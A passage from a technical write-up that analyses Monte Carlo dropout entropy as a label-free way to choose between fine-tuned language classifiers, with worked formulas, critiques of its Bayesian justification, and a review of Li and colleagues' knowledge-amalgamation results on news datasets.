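Li and colleagues expect the right model's parameters to fit the input well, so that small perturbations barely change its output. They expect the same perturbations to change a wrong model's output drastically. For two labels, a short calculation shows how large the change must be.

With two labels, the probability of the top label is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid of the margin z, where z is the top label's logit minus the other label's. Suppose that over many dropout passes the margin follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Wang and Manning, in *Fast dropout training* (2013), justify a normal approximation of this kind by the central limit theorem, since each logit is a sum over many units that are randomly dropped.

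The average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution has no exact formula. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation from the early 1990s. It replaces the sigmoid with Φ(z√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and the constant makes the two curves equally steep at zero. The average of this new curve does have an exact formula, and changing Φ back into a sigmoid gives

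p̄ ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

With a mean margin of 6, the result depends heavily on s:

| Standard deviation s | Divisor √(1 + πs²/8) | Averaged probability | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.994 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 3.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The formula slightly overstates the effect at large margins (for s = 1 the exact average is about 0.996), but it correctly shows that a standard deviation much smaller than the margin barely changes the entropy, while one as large as the margin raises it greatly.

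The divisor acts like the temperature τ in temperature scaling, but it is never below 1, needs no labels, and varies by input. Dropout can therefore change how a two-label model's inputs rank by confidence, which a single temperature cannot do. For example, the confidence for an input with m = 6 and s = 6 falls from 0.998 to 0.82, while the confidence for one with m = 3 and s = 1 falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the second input now ranks higher.

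Kristiadi and colleagues illustrate the difference on a toy problem with two classes. A classifier with the best single temperature remained overconfident far from the training data, while versions with a normal distribution over the weights were confident only near the data. They obtained that distribution with the Laplace approximation, so their example supports a correction that varies by input, but not dropout in particular. Averaging over dropout masks can also change the predicted label, which their approximation never does.

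The same formula shows when dropout corrects a wrong choice. Suppose the right model has m = 3 and s = 1, and the wrong one has m = 6. Dropout reverses the choice only if the wrong model's s exceeds about 3.4. If its margin varies less than that, the user still chooses the wrong model, however many passes they run.

Model B's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.71 for two reasons. Its margin was 4.6 with dropout off but averaged only 1.8 over the four passes, which by itself would lower the probability to 0.86. The variation around that average (s = 2.1) accounts for the rest of the fall. The formula predicts a final probability of 0.74.

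What determines s is easiest to see when the only active dropout layer is the one just before the classification layer. If unit i contributes cᵢ to the margin, then m = Σᵢ cᵢ and

s² = r/(1 − r) · Σᵢ cᵢ²

When r = 0.1 and 600 units contribute 0.01 each, the margin is 6 and s is 0.08, so the score barely changes. If 53 units contribute 2 each and 50 units contribute −2 each, the margin is still 6, but s is 6.8 and the averaged probability falls to about 0.80. Dropout therefore changes a margin much more when it is a small difference between large opposing contributions than when it is the sum of many small contributions in the same direction.

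The second possibility is more worrying for the news pair. A match report full of transfer fees could activate hundreds of features that all favor Business over Science/Technology. The margin would be large and stable, so the Business and Science/Technology classifier would stay confident with dropout on. The calculation has no term for whether an article belongs to the classifier's topics, so it detects articles on other topics only to the extent that they produce unstable margins.

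Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, then rotated an image of a 1 through 12 positions and ran 100 stochastic passes on each. The classifier labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the first image, the logits were far apart and the passes agreed. For the middle images, the ranges of the logits for different digits overlapped, and a digit's softmax probability could vary between passes from almost 0 to almost 1.

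The formula for s² also shows that the dropout rate sets the scale of the score. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 nearly doubles s without any change to the model's weights. In tests on three-dimensional scenes, *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020) found that entropy increased with the rate between 0.05 and 0.4. Two candidates with different rates may therefore have different scores for reasons unrelated to the input. Using the same rate for both removes the direct effect of the rate, but a model trained with more dropout may also have learned to depend less on individual units, which could still affect its score.

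### How many passes are enough

If the top label's probability has a standard deviation of σ across passes, its average over K passes has a standard error of σ/√K. For Model B, σ is 0.28, so the standard error is 0.14 with 4 passes, 0.07 with 16 and 0.03 with 100.

The number of passes needed depends on how close the two models' averages are. Suppose each of B's passes is equally likely to give 0.99, 0.60, 0.95 or 0.30, and A's average is always 0.98. B then has the lower entropy a quarter of the time with one pass, 1 in 16 times with two, and 1 in 256 times with four. But if B, the wrong model, had a true average of 0.96 with σ = 0.08, it would be only one standard error below A even with 16 passes, and the rule would sometimes pick it by chance.

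Reports from practice suggest that a few dozen passes are usually plenty:

- Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots of continuous predictions but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.
- Holm and colleagues measured the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of the averaged predictions on 20 newsgroup subjects. It was 0.821 with one pass, 0.862 with 10, 0.859 with 50 and 0.857 with 1,000.
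- *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) compared certainty estimates for an image model with the estimate from 100 passes. The difference was largest below 10 passes, shrank gradually up to 40 and then stayed roughly constant.
- *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and reports that 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

None of these tests compares two models on the same input. The F1 results are based on the predicted label, which can stabilize long before the entropy does.

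Using few passes also biases the entropy downward. Entropy is a concave function, so random errors in the average lower it more than they raise it. The expected shortfall with K passes, compared with infinitely many, is approximately (1/2K) Σ_y σ²(y)/p̄(y), which is the earlier approximation of mutual information divided by K. For an input with a mutual information of 0.22 nats, the shortfall is about 0.055 nats with 4 passes and 0.014 with 16. The estimate of mutual information falls short by the same amount, because the average entropy of the separate passes does not have this bias. With a single pass, the estimate is zero for every input.

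*Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* used a variant of MC dropout that removes connections instead of units. As expected, measured entropy rose slightly as the number of passes increased.

The bias is largest where passes disagree most, so it makes the unstable candidate look better than it is. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, correct their estimates with the jackknife, which recomputes a score K times, leaving out a different one of the K passes each time. The corrected score is K times the original minus (K − 1) times the average of the recomputed scores. In the worked example, this raises B's normalised dropout entropy from 0.87 to 0.97 and leaves A's at 0.14. A correction based on four passes is itself noisy, and at 16 passes the bias matters only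 when the candidates' scores are close.

Christensen and colleagues also show that the number of passes limits the possible scores. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of labels or of the number of passes, whichever is smaller. With 20 labels and four passes, the limit is 1.39 nats, compared with 3.00 if only the number of labels mattered. Mutual information must also be smaller than the average entropy of the passes when every pass is nearly certain of the same label.

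In tests on image classifiers, mutual information's share of the total entropy fell to about 20% in the largest networks, even though those networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. A rule that chooses between a large and a small model by comparing their mutual information would therefore probably favour the large one.

More passes reduce sampling error, but they don't make the masked networks less similar. Shelmanov and colleagues note that networks with ordinary dropout masks usually make highly correlated predictions. If a model is wrong and no likely mask changes its margin, averaging a thousand passes will give just as high a confidence as averaging ten.

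### The cost of N models and K passes

With K dropout passes per candidate, choosing between N candidates takes N × K runs per input, compared with N for single-pass entropy. Ten candidates with 16 passes each need 160 runs, nearly all of them on models whose answers the system discards. Routing inputs with a small separate classifier would avoid this, but training one requires examples of each candidate's topics.

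The passes don't depend on one another, so a user can copy the input K times into one batch and give each copy its own masks. Gal and Ghahramani point out that this can be as fast as a single ordinary run, but only if the hardware has room for all the copies at once. The total computation is the same as running the passes one at a time. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* splits its 30 passes into groups of five to fit them into memory.

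Holm and colleagues reduce the computation by running the early part of the network once, storing the result and repeating only the last part with dropout on. This works because their early layers contain no active dropout. When every dropout layer in BERT is active, the first masks come right after the embeddings, so almost none of the computation can be reused between passes.

If dropout is active only before the classification layer, the user can avoid sampling. One ordinary run provides every contribution cᵢ, the formulas above turn them into m and s, and the margin approximation gives the averaged probability. Wang and Manning used the same idea to make training with dropout about ten times faster. The shortcut omits instability from the earlier layers, which contain most of the model's parameters.

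## Theory and small-scale tests: does dropout measure what a model does not know?

Dropout entropy rises when random masks make a model's margin unstable. It can detect what a model does not know only if margins are less stable on inputs unlike the training data. The main theoretical reason to expect this is Gal and Ghahramani's argument that averaging over masks approximates Bayesian inference about the network's weights. Critics have since found gaps in the argument, and in some small tests the spread across masks was no wider where a network had no training data than where it had plenty.

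### The Bayesian derivation

A Bayesian treatment of a network keeps many weight settings instead of one. It starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before training. The training data D turn this into a posterior p(w | D), which favors weights that fit the data. The prediction for an input x is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

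Many weight settings may classify the training articles equally well but disagree about a match report. The averaged prediction is then close to even, as a selection rule needs it to be. Computing this average exactly is impractical for large networks, so Gal and Ghahramani approximate it in four steps:

1. Give each weight a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l, where the user chooses l.
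2. Replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w). A draw from q takes a fixed weight matrix M and sets each column to zero with probability r, so each draw is one masked network.
3. Choose M so that q is as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the same as minimising −∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q ‖ prior).
4. Predict by averaging over draws from q, which is what K stochastic passes do.

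Step 3 connects the theory to ordinary training. The first term is the training loss averaged over masks, and dropout training estimates it by drawing one random mask per example. In a network with many hidden units, the second term is approximately a penalty on squared weights, that is, weight decay. For a classifier trained on N examples, the whole expression matches the usual loss if the weight decay has strength

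λ = (1 − r) l² / 2N

Gal and Ghahramani conclude that a network trained with dropout already approximates a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, and a deep one stacks several. With common settings, a Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the data. But step 3 finds only the best q of its kind, and the derivation does not limit how far that q is from the posterior.

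Gal and Ghahramani also tested the idea on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. Beyond the last measurement, a ReLU network with dropout off predicted a value that made no sense, with high confidence. With dropout on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the spread across passes grew with distance from the data. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off, the spread stayed bounded.

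The growth in the ReLU network may come more from the size of the inputs than from missing data. ReLU outputs can grow without limit as the input grows, and the effect of dropping them grows too. BERT rescales the values in each layer to a standard size, so this probably would not make its predictions less stable on foreign text.

On ten regression datasets, dropout gave the correct test values a higher average log-probability than two specialised Bayesian methods did. But the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and Gal and Ghahramani tuned a separate noise parameter on validation data, so the result is weak evidence about how dropout performs on unfamiliar inputs.

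### Conditions that fine-tuning does not meet

Gal and Ghahramani's proof assumes dropout before every weight matrix. BERT drops units from a sublayer's output before adding it to the sublayer's input, so a dropped unit usually still reaches the next matrix with a nonzero value. BERT also drops attention weights, which are computed from each input and are not parameters. The masks still produce a spread of predictions, but q, the proof's distribution over weights, no longer describes it. Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier used dropout only before its last fully connected layer. q contains a single weight setting for the layers without dropout, so the score cannot reflect uncertainty about their weights.

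The prior also fits fine-tuning badly. It has mean zero, while fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights and usually stays near them. Solving the formula for l shows which prior a given weight decay implies. With r = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and 60,000 training articles, the prior's standard deviation is 0.027. With 6,000 articles and the same λ, it is 0.087. With no weight decay, the prior is infinitely wide. Developers who use the same nonzero weight decay for datasets of different sizes therefore assume a different prior for each.

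The derivation applies to the M that minimises the objective, but fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data. In the carbon dioxide test, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different uncertainty early in training but almost the same after convergence. A short fine-tuning run might end before such differences disappear. The derivation also no longer applies if the dropout rate changes at inference, because training fitted M for the original rate.

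### A spread that depends on the dropout rate

A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. If someone initially considers every probability of heads equally likely for a coin, their posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14 after 5 heads in 10 tosses and 0.016 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of a dropout network's predictions need not shrink with more data. Repeating every training example a thousand times leaves the distribution of predictions across random dropout masks unchanged. The loss is an average over examples plus a penalty on the weights, so duplication does not change it, and the masks depend only on the dropout rate.

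Osband and colleagues call their lemma somewhat contrived. The lemma also keeps weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula requires weaker weight decay as N grows. Following the formula could change the fitted weights and therefore the spread of the predictions, but the dropout masks would still have the same distribution.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a network simple enough to solve, correcting and extending a 2016 calculation by Osband. The network adds up K weights, drops each with probability r, and learns to predict a set of numbers with average ȳ. If all the weights converge to the same value, the variance across masks is

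K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

For large K this is close to r/(1 − r) · ȳ²/K, which is the earlier formula for s² with K equal contributions. It depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the output, but not on the number of training examples or their noise. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with K = 500 and 3,200 training values averaging 10:

| Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured, data with standard deviation 1 | Measured, data with standard deviation 10 |
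| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

A Bayesian estimate of the average, with a flat prior and known noise, would have a variance of 0.0003 for the quieter data and 0.031 for the noisier data. The dropout variance barely changed in response to this hundredfold difference in the correct variance, but it more than tripled when the dropout rate was raised from 0.2 to 0.5.

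A small non-linear network trained on 32,000 examples behaved similarly. When the target was a constant plus noise and the last layer had a bias term, which dropout does not remove, training stored the constant in the bias and set the weights to zero, so the spread of the dropout predictions vanished. Without the bias, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate. For other target functions, the spread was proportional to the output.

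One fix is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replace the on-or-off masks with a continuous approximation, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. This avoids training a separate network for each candidate rate, which they consider prohibitive for large models. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve dropout's approximation to exact inference, but point out that there is still no guarantee on the size of the error.

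The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that in the standard method, the user sets the dropout rate and the variational fit does not change it. Users may choose the rate for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy was highest for rates between 8% and 18%, and the astronomers chose 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy. Learning the rates for the news classifiers would require fine-tuning them again on labelled articles, which someone with only the finished weights cannot do.

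### Disputes over the prior and the posterior

Gaussian dropout multiplies units by random numbers around 1 instead of removing them. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) proved that its prior generally leaves the posterior undefined, because the prior's total probability is infinite. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a different prior to fix this. Ordinary dropout, the kind in BERT, does not have this problem, because Gal and Ghahramani give it a normal prior.

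Ordinary dropout has a different problem, which is that the KL divergence in step 3 is undefined. There are finitely many masks, so q puts all its probability on finitely many weight settings, and a normal prior gives any finite set of points a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with an extremely narrow normal distribution, which makes the divergence finite. The part of it that grows as the distributions get narrower does not depend on M, so it does not affect the choice of M.

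Hron and colleagues proved that, once the constant is subtracted, the objective approaches a well-defined limit with the same gradients as the loss Gal and Ghahramani use. But the limit is no longer a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model, so it may be a poor guide for choosing settings such as the width of the prior. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why people usually have to tune those settings on validation data.

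Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to q itself, the distribution that dropout uses to approximate the posterior. They fitted a curve made of ten weighted bumps to noisy data, a problem whose exact posterior has a formula. Dropout can keep or drop each weight, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. None was the true curve, so q gave it a probability of zero, and q's KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for five approximations based on normal distributions.

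The infinite divergence is a less serious problem than the location of the 1,024 curves. A thousand samples from the exact posterior would also give zero probability to every other weight setting, yet their average would be an excellent prediction. With dropout, once training has fixed M, every other curve comes from setting some of M's weights to zero. Where the curves lie therefore depends on how the network spreads its computation across units, and not directly on which other weights would fit the data.

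Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout adds an assumption that each weight is absent with a certain probability. MC dropout then draws masks, which determine what to remove, without updating this assumption on the data. A mask that ruins the fit to the training articles is therefore as likely as one that removes the same number of units and preserves the fit.

### Tests against exact and sampled posteriors

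Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network on problems with a known answer. The target was sin(4x) plus a random quadratic, for x between −1.3 and 1.3. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points, leaving a gap between −0.5 and 0.5, and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. They compared the 95% intervals near the training points, in the gap and beyond the outermost points.

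| | Gaussian process | Bayesian neural network | MC dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Smooth covariance function, fitted to the data | Two hidden layers of tanh units | Two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, dropout rate 0.15 |
| Source of the uncertainty | Posterior from a formula | Weights sampled from the posterior | Random masks |
| Interval in the gap and beyond the data | Wider than near the data | Wider than near the data | About the same as near the data |
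| Interval near the data when noise rises to 0.2 | Wider | About the same | Wider |

More training points improved the fit of all three methods, but the dropout interval stayed roughly constant across the inputs. In a two-dimensional version, the training data surrounded an empty region where the true function oscillated. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, gave higher uncertainty inside the region than outside it. A dropout network with two hidden layers of 124 units needed 10,000 points to fit the surrounding data about as well as the Gaussian process did. The network's variance was the same inside the region as outside, even though its errors inside were large.

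The flat intervals do not seem to come from an unlucky training run. Four dropout networks that differed only in their random seed had mean squared errors between 0.14 and 0.33, but their intervals showed the same pattern. Across 100 seeds, the error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156.

Djupskås and colleagues plot the interval widths but do not measure how much they differ. They used only one dropout rate, and their Bayesian network had tanh units while the dropout network had ReLUs, so the networks differed in more than the inference method. They say that rejecting MC dropout altogether would require more experiments. Their result also differs from the carbon dioxide test, in which a much larger ReLU network did become more uncertain beyond its data. The spread of dropout's predictions can therefore grow away from the data, but the derivation does not guarantee that it will.

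### One solution or several

Djupskås and colleagues got intervals much closer to the Bayesian ones by combining networks trained from different random seeds. The networks' predictions were similar near the training points, where the data constrained them, and differed in the gap. Without dropout, the intervals were even closer to the Bayesian ones.

In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg explain this using the loss landscape, the surface formed by the training loss over all possible weights. Separately trained networks settle in different low-loss regions, with barriers of high loss between them. The masked versions of one network stay around a single region, so comparing them does not reveal disagreements between solutions that fit the data equally well. The many separate points in q, which Gal and Ghahramani describe as highly multimodal, are all masked copies of one solution. Gillis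 and Trappenberg conclude that MC dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

An ensemble of separately trained networks, usually five, multiplies the compute needed for training and the storage by the number of networks. The review also reports that the ensemble's advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated, and that common measures on familiar data exaggerate the gain unless researchers control for calibration.

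The contrast between ensembles and dropout may be smaller for fine-tuned models. Five copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same articles all start from the same pre-trained weights, so they may end up more alike than five networks trained from scratch. Training the copies also takes labelled data. Someone with only one finished version of each news classifier can use dropout but cannot build an ensemble.

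### What a selection rule needs from the score

These small tests refute the general claim that dropout uncertainty behaves like a posterior. They don't show how a fine-tuned text classifier behaves, because most of them concern regression, where the spread is the uncertainty score. In a two-label classifier, the averaged probability depends on both the spread s and the average margin m.

Suppose m equals the single-pass margin and s is the same for every input, as in the flat intervals of Djupskås and colleagues. Dropout then works like temperature scaling with one temperature per model, so it cannot change the ranking of one model's inputs. The dropout rate and the network's structure would set that temperature instead of labelled examples, so we would have little reason to expect it to be right.

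If s is instead proportional to m, as in some of Verdoja and Kyrki's tests, a larger margin still means a lower entropy, so the ranking again stays the same. Dropout can distinguish familiar inputs from foreign ones better than single-pass entropy only if the margin is less stable, relative to its size, on the foreign ones.

Even an exact posterior might not show what a model does not know. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from the error of a model that cannot represent the truth, and the posterior covers only uncertainty about the parameters. If every weight setting that fits the Business and Science/Technology articles labels a match report as Business, exact inference will also give that label high confidence.

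A selection rule can still work when its score approximates the posterior poorly. Suppose the right model has a margin of 3 and the wrong one a margin of 6, and exact posteriors would give them spreads of 2 and 12. The averaged probabilities would be 0.87 and 0.69, so a rule that picks the higher one would choose the right model. If dropout produced half of each spread, the probabilities would both be too high, at 0.93 and 0.82, but the rule would make the same choice. If dropout produced half of the right model's spread and a quarter of the wrong one's, the probabilities would be 0.93 and 0.94, and the rule would choose the wrong model. The theory does not determine which outcome is more common among fine-tuned classifiers, so finding out requires measuring selection accuracy.

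## The direct experiment: picking the right teacher without labels

Li and colleagues, who built the pair of news classifiers, came closest to measuring how often Monte-Carlo dropout picks the right teacher. But they chose between the classifiers only to get training targets for a new model, so most of their results are accuracies of that model, and we can only infer selection accuracy from them.

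### Several teachers, one student

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Normally both have the same label set. Li and colleagues instead took several teachers with separate label sets and trained one student on all the labels together. They called this knowledge amalgamation in *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models*, and knowledge integration in the version they published in 2022. The method's name changed from MUKA to MUKI, but the procedure stayed the same. It has four steps:

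1. Fine-tune each teacher on its own part of the label set, for three passes through the data, and then freeze its weights.
2. Compute each teacher's dropout entropy on every unlabelled text, from 16 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1.
3. Use these scores to combine the teachers' predictions into one set of target probabilities over all the labels.
4. Train the student to match the targets, again for three passes.

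The teachers and the student were all BERT-base models with 110 million parameters, or a Chinese equivalent for Chinese text. With two teachers, scoring the 120,000 AG News training articles takes about 3.8 million runs. These runs are needed only during training, and the finished student needs one run per article.

Li and colleagues write the student's loss as KL(S(x) ‖ T(x)), where S(x) is the student's output and T(x) is the target. As written, this loss is infinite whenever the target gives a label zero probability, which happens under one of their two rules. They presumably computed KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)), the usual form in distillation.

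### From uncertainty scores to training targets

Before training any student, Li and colleagues plotted the two teachers' scores on 1,000 random AG News articles. The single-pass scores overlapped heavily because the wrong teacher often scored close to zero. The dropout entropy distributions were clearly further apart, though they still overlapped.

The hard rule takes all its targets from the teacher with the lowest normalised dropout entropy, uᵢ / log |Yᵢ|, where uᵢ is the dropout entropy of teacher i and Yᵢ its label set. It gives every label outside that teacher's set a probability of zero. The soft rule mixes the teachers. It turns each score into a confidence cᵢ and then into a weight wᵢ:

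cᵢ = 1 − uᵢ / log |Yᵢ|

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Here τ controls how evenly the weights are spread across the teachers, and is unrelated to the temperature that calibrates a classifier's logits. As τ approaches zero, the soft rule becomes the hard rule. Li and colleagues tried eight values from 0.01 to 10 and used 0.2. Student accuracy peaked between 0.2 and 0.5 and dropped sharply at high values, where every teacher gets nearly the same weight.

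In the earlier worked example, the World and Sports classifier had a normalised dropout entropy of 0.14 on a match report, and the Business and Science/Technology classifier had 0.87. Their confidences are 0.86 and 0.13, which give weights of about 0.97 and 0.03. The student's target is roughly 0.955 for Sports, 0.025 for Business, 0.02 for World and almost nothing for Science/Technology. If we used the single-pass entropies of 0.14 and 0.08 instead, the weights would be 0.43 and 0.57, and Business would become the most probable label.

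Some texts leave the teachers almost tied. Li and colleagues therefore multiply each text's loss by the margin

v = c_max − c_sec

which is the gap between the highest and second-highest confidence. In the worked example, the margin is 0.73 with dropout entropy and 0.06 with single-pass entropy, so the mistaken target would count for about a twelfth as much as the correct one. Li and colleagues checked the idea against a model trained on all the labels. Where the margin was at least 0.5, the combined targets were much closer to that model's predictions than the targets of ordinary distillation were.

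### Results on four datasets

Besides AG News, the tests covered THUCNews (Chinese news in ten classes), Google Snippets (short web texts in eight classes) and 5Abstracts Group (academic abstracts from five fields). Each dataset had two teachers. Both teachers had the same number of labels except on 5Abstracts, where one had two and the other had three.

The comparison methods combine the teachers without estimating their uncertainty:

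- The ensemble places the two teachers' logits side by side and picks the label with the largest. It trains no student.
- Vanilla KD trains a student to match the probabilities that those combined logits give.
- DFA and CFL also push the student's internal values towards the teachers'.
- UHC splits the student's logits into one group per teacher and trains each group to match its own teacher, so it never has to decide which teacher is right.

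The table gives accuracies in percent from *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models*. The "perfect choice" row is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the right teacher. It equals the sum of the two teachers' accuracies because each teacher can be right only on its own share of the test set.

| Method | AG News | THUCNews | Google Snippets | 5Abstracts | Average |
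| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student trained on labels | 94.6 | 97.8 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 93.1 |
| Perfect choice of teacher | 97.4 | 98.6 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 95.8 |
| Ensemble | 59.8 | 93.1 | 80.4 | 62.3 | 73.9 |
| Vanilla KD | 63.1 | 94.9 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| DFA | 66.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 | 57.7 | 75.3 |
| CFL | 61.4 | 95.1 | 84.5 | 61.6 | 75.7 |
| UHC | 78.8 | 92.1 | 86.3 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| Dropout entropy, hard rule | 87.0 | 97.2 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 |
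| Dropout entropy, soft rule | 87.1 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 79.3 | 87.9 |

Both dropout rules beat every baseline on every dataset. On average, they closed just over half the gap between UHC and the student trained on labels. The gains were largest on AG News and 5Abstracts, where the baselines were weakest.

A perfect choice of teacher would beat the student trained on labels on all four datasets, because knowing the right teacher rules out the other teacher's labels. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat that student as an upper bound. On AG News, the dropout student is about 10 points below a perfect choice.

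The ensemble is also a selection rule, since it takes its answer from whichever teacher has the largest logit. Its answer is correct only if that teacher is the right one and labels the text correctly. On AG News, the right teachers together mislabel 2.6% of the test articles, so the ensemble's selection accuracy must be between 59.8% and 62.4%, little better than a coin toss. On THUCNews it must be between 93.1% and 94.5%, so even this crude rule almost always found the right teacher.

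Two details of the setup make these results look more reliable than they are. Li and colleagues assumed that no labels were available for training the student, but they used a labeled validation set to test it every 100 steps and kept the best version. The baselines were probably selected the same way, so the comparison may still be fair, but someone with no labels at all could expect somewhat lower scores. The results are also averages over three random seeds, but the teachers' accuracies have a standard deviation of zero, so all three runs seem to have used the same two teachers. If so, the reported deviations leave out the variation between different pairs of teachers.

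### Removing dropout

To isolate the contribution of dropout, Li and colleagues reduced the 16 passes to one and kept the rest of the method. They also tested the method without re-weighting:

| | AG News, hard | AG News, soft | THUCNews, hard | THUCNews, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 87.0 | 87.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| One pass instead of 16 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| No re-weighting | 85.5 | 86.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 |

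On AG News, the hard rule lost 22 points when it used one pass instead of 16, which is the most direct evidence that dropout improves a choice between fine-tuned language models. With one pass, the hard rule was also far worse than UHC, which reached 78.8% without choosing a teacher. On THUCNews, the same change lowered the hard rule's result by 0.2 points, less than the combined standard deviations of the two results, so the other 15 passes would add almost nothing to a choice between those teachers.

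Neither version of the paper specifies whether the one-pass method kept dropout on. Li and colleagues describe it as a single forward estimation, with K = 1 in their formula for the averaged probabilities. Taken literally, the formula then gives one stochastic pass with dropout on. But a single forward estimation could also mean an ordinary run with dropout off, which is what a user would do in practice.

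The difference could affect the result in either direction. In the worked example, an ordinary run always picks the wrong model, while a single stochastic pass picks the wrong model only a quarter of the time. But if the right model had a small, steady lead with dropout off, one random mask could reverse a correct choice, and part of the benefit of 16 passes would come from averaging away noise that an ordinary run doesn't have. Independently of this test, the plots of single-pass entropy show that ordinary predictions separated the AG News teachers badly.

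The one-pass version also changed two parts of the method at once, because the same scores determine both the choice of teacher and the re-weighting margins. If both teachers have near-zero entropy on most articles, most margins are also near zero, and the student learns mainly from the few remaining articles. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from losing usable training data rather than from worse choices of teacher. A version with one pass and no re-weighting would have separated the two effects, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

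Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to overconfidence. They report that on out-of-distribution texts, the AG News teachers had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 45.4%, against 19.5% for the THUCNews teachers. These figures are slightly too low to be the ECE on foreign texts alone. No answer is correct on those texts, so the ECE equals the average confidence, which is at least 50% with two labels (AG News) and at least 20% with five (THUCNews). Li and colleagues may have included some familiar texts, or counted some answers on foreign texts as correct.

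Even if the figures are comparable, they don't show that the AG News teachers were more overconfident once the number of labels is taken into account. On foreign texts, a two-label teacher that did no better than chance would have an ECE of 50%, and a five-label teacher would have 20%. That 30-point gap is larger than the 26-point gap between the reported figures. The more useful lesson may be that single-pass scores fail when each candidate has few labels.

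### More teachers

THUCNews has ten labels, enough for Li and colleagues to also divide them among three, four and five teachers, which partly tests this. The first row of figures below is again the sum of the teachers' accuracies.

| | Two teachers (5, 5 labels) | Three (3, 3, 4) | Four (2, 2, 2, 4) | Five (2 each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect choice of teacher | 98.6 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
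| Ensemble | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 80.6 |
| Best trained baseline | 95.1 | 93.9 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Dropout entropy, hard rule | 97.2 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 90.5 |
| Dropout entropy, soft rule | 97.2 | 94.7 | 93.6 | 90.5 |

The lead over the best baseline was only 0.8 points with three teachers, which was not statistically significant, but 14 points with four. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher with four labels produces a wider range of logits than the teachers with two, which biases any method that compares logits directly. Their own scores are computed from probabilities and account for the number of labels, so the bias affected them much less.

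The dropout student's score still fell by almost 7 points when the number of teachers rose from two to five. A perfect choice among the five would have scored 99.0%, so the quality of the teachers doesn't explain the drop. It probably happened because each extra candidate adds another chance for a wrong model to be confident, and because each of the five had only two labels. Without a one-pass test for these settings, we can't tell how much of the remaining advantage came from dropout.

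### Teachers of different sizes

All the teachers so far were the same size. In another test, Li and colleagues paired BERT-base with BERT-large, which has 24 layers instead of 12:

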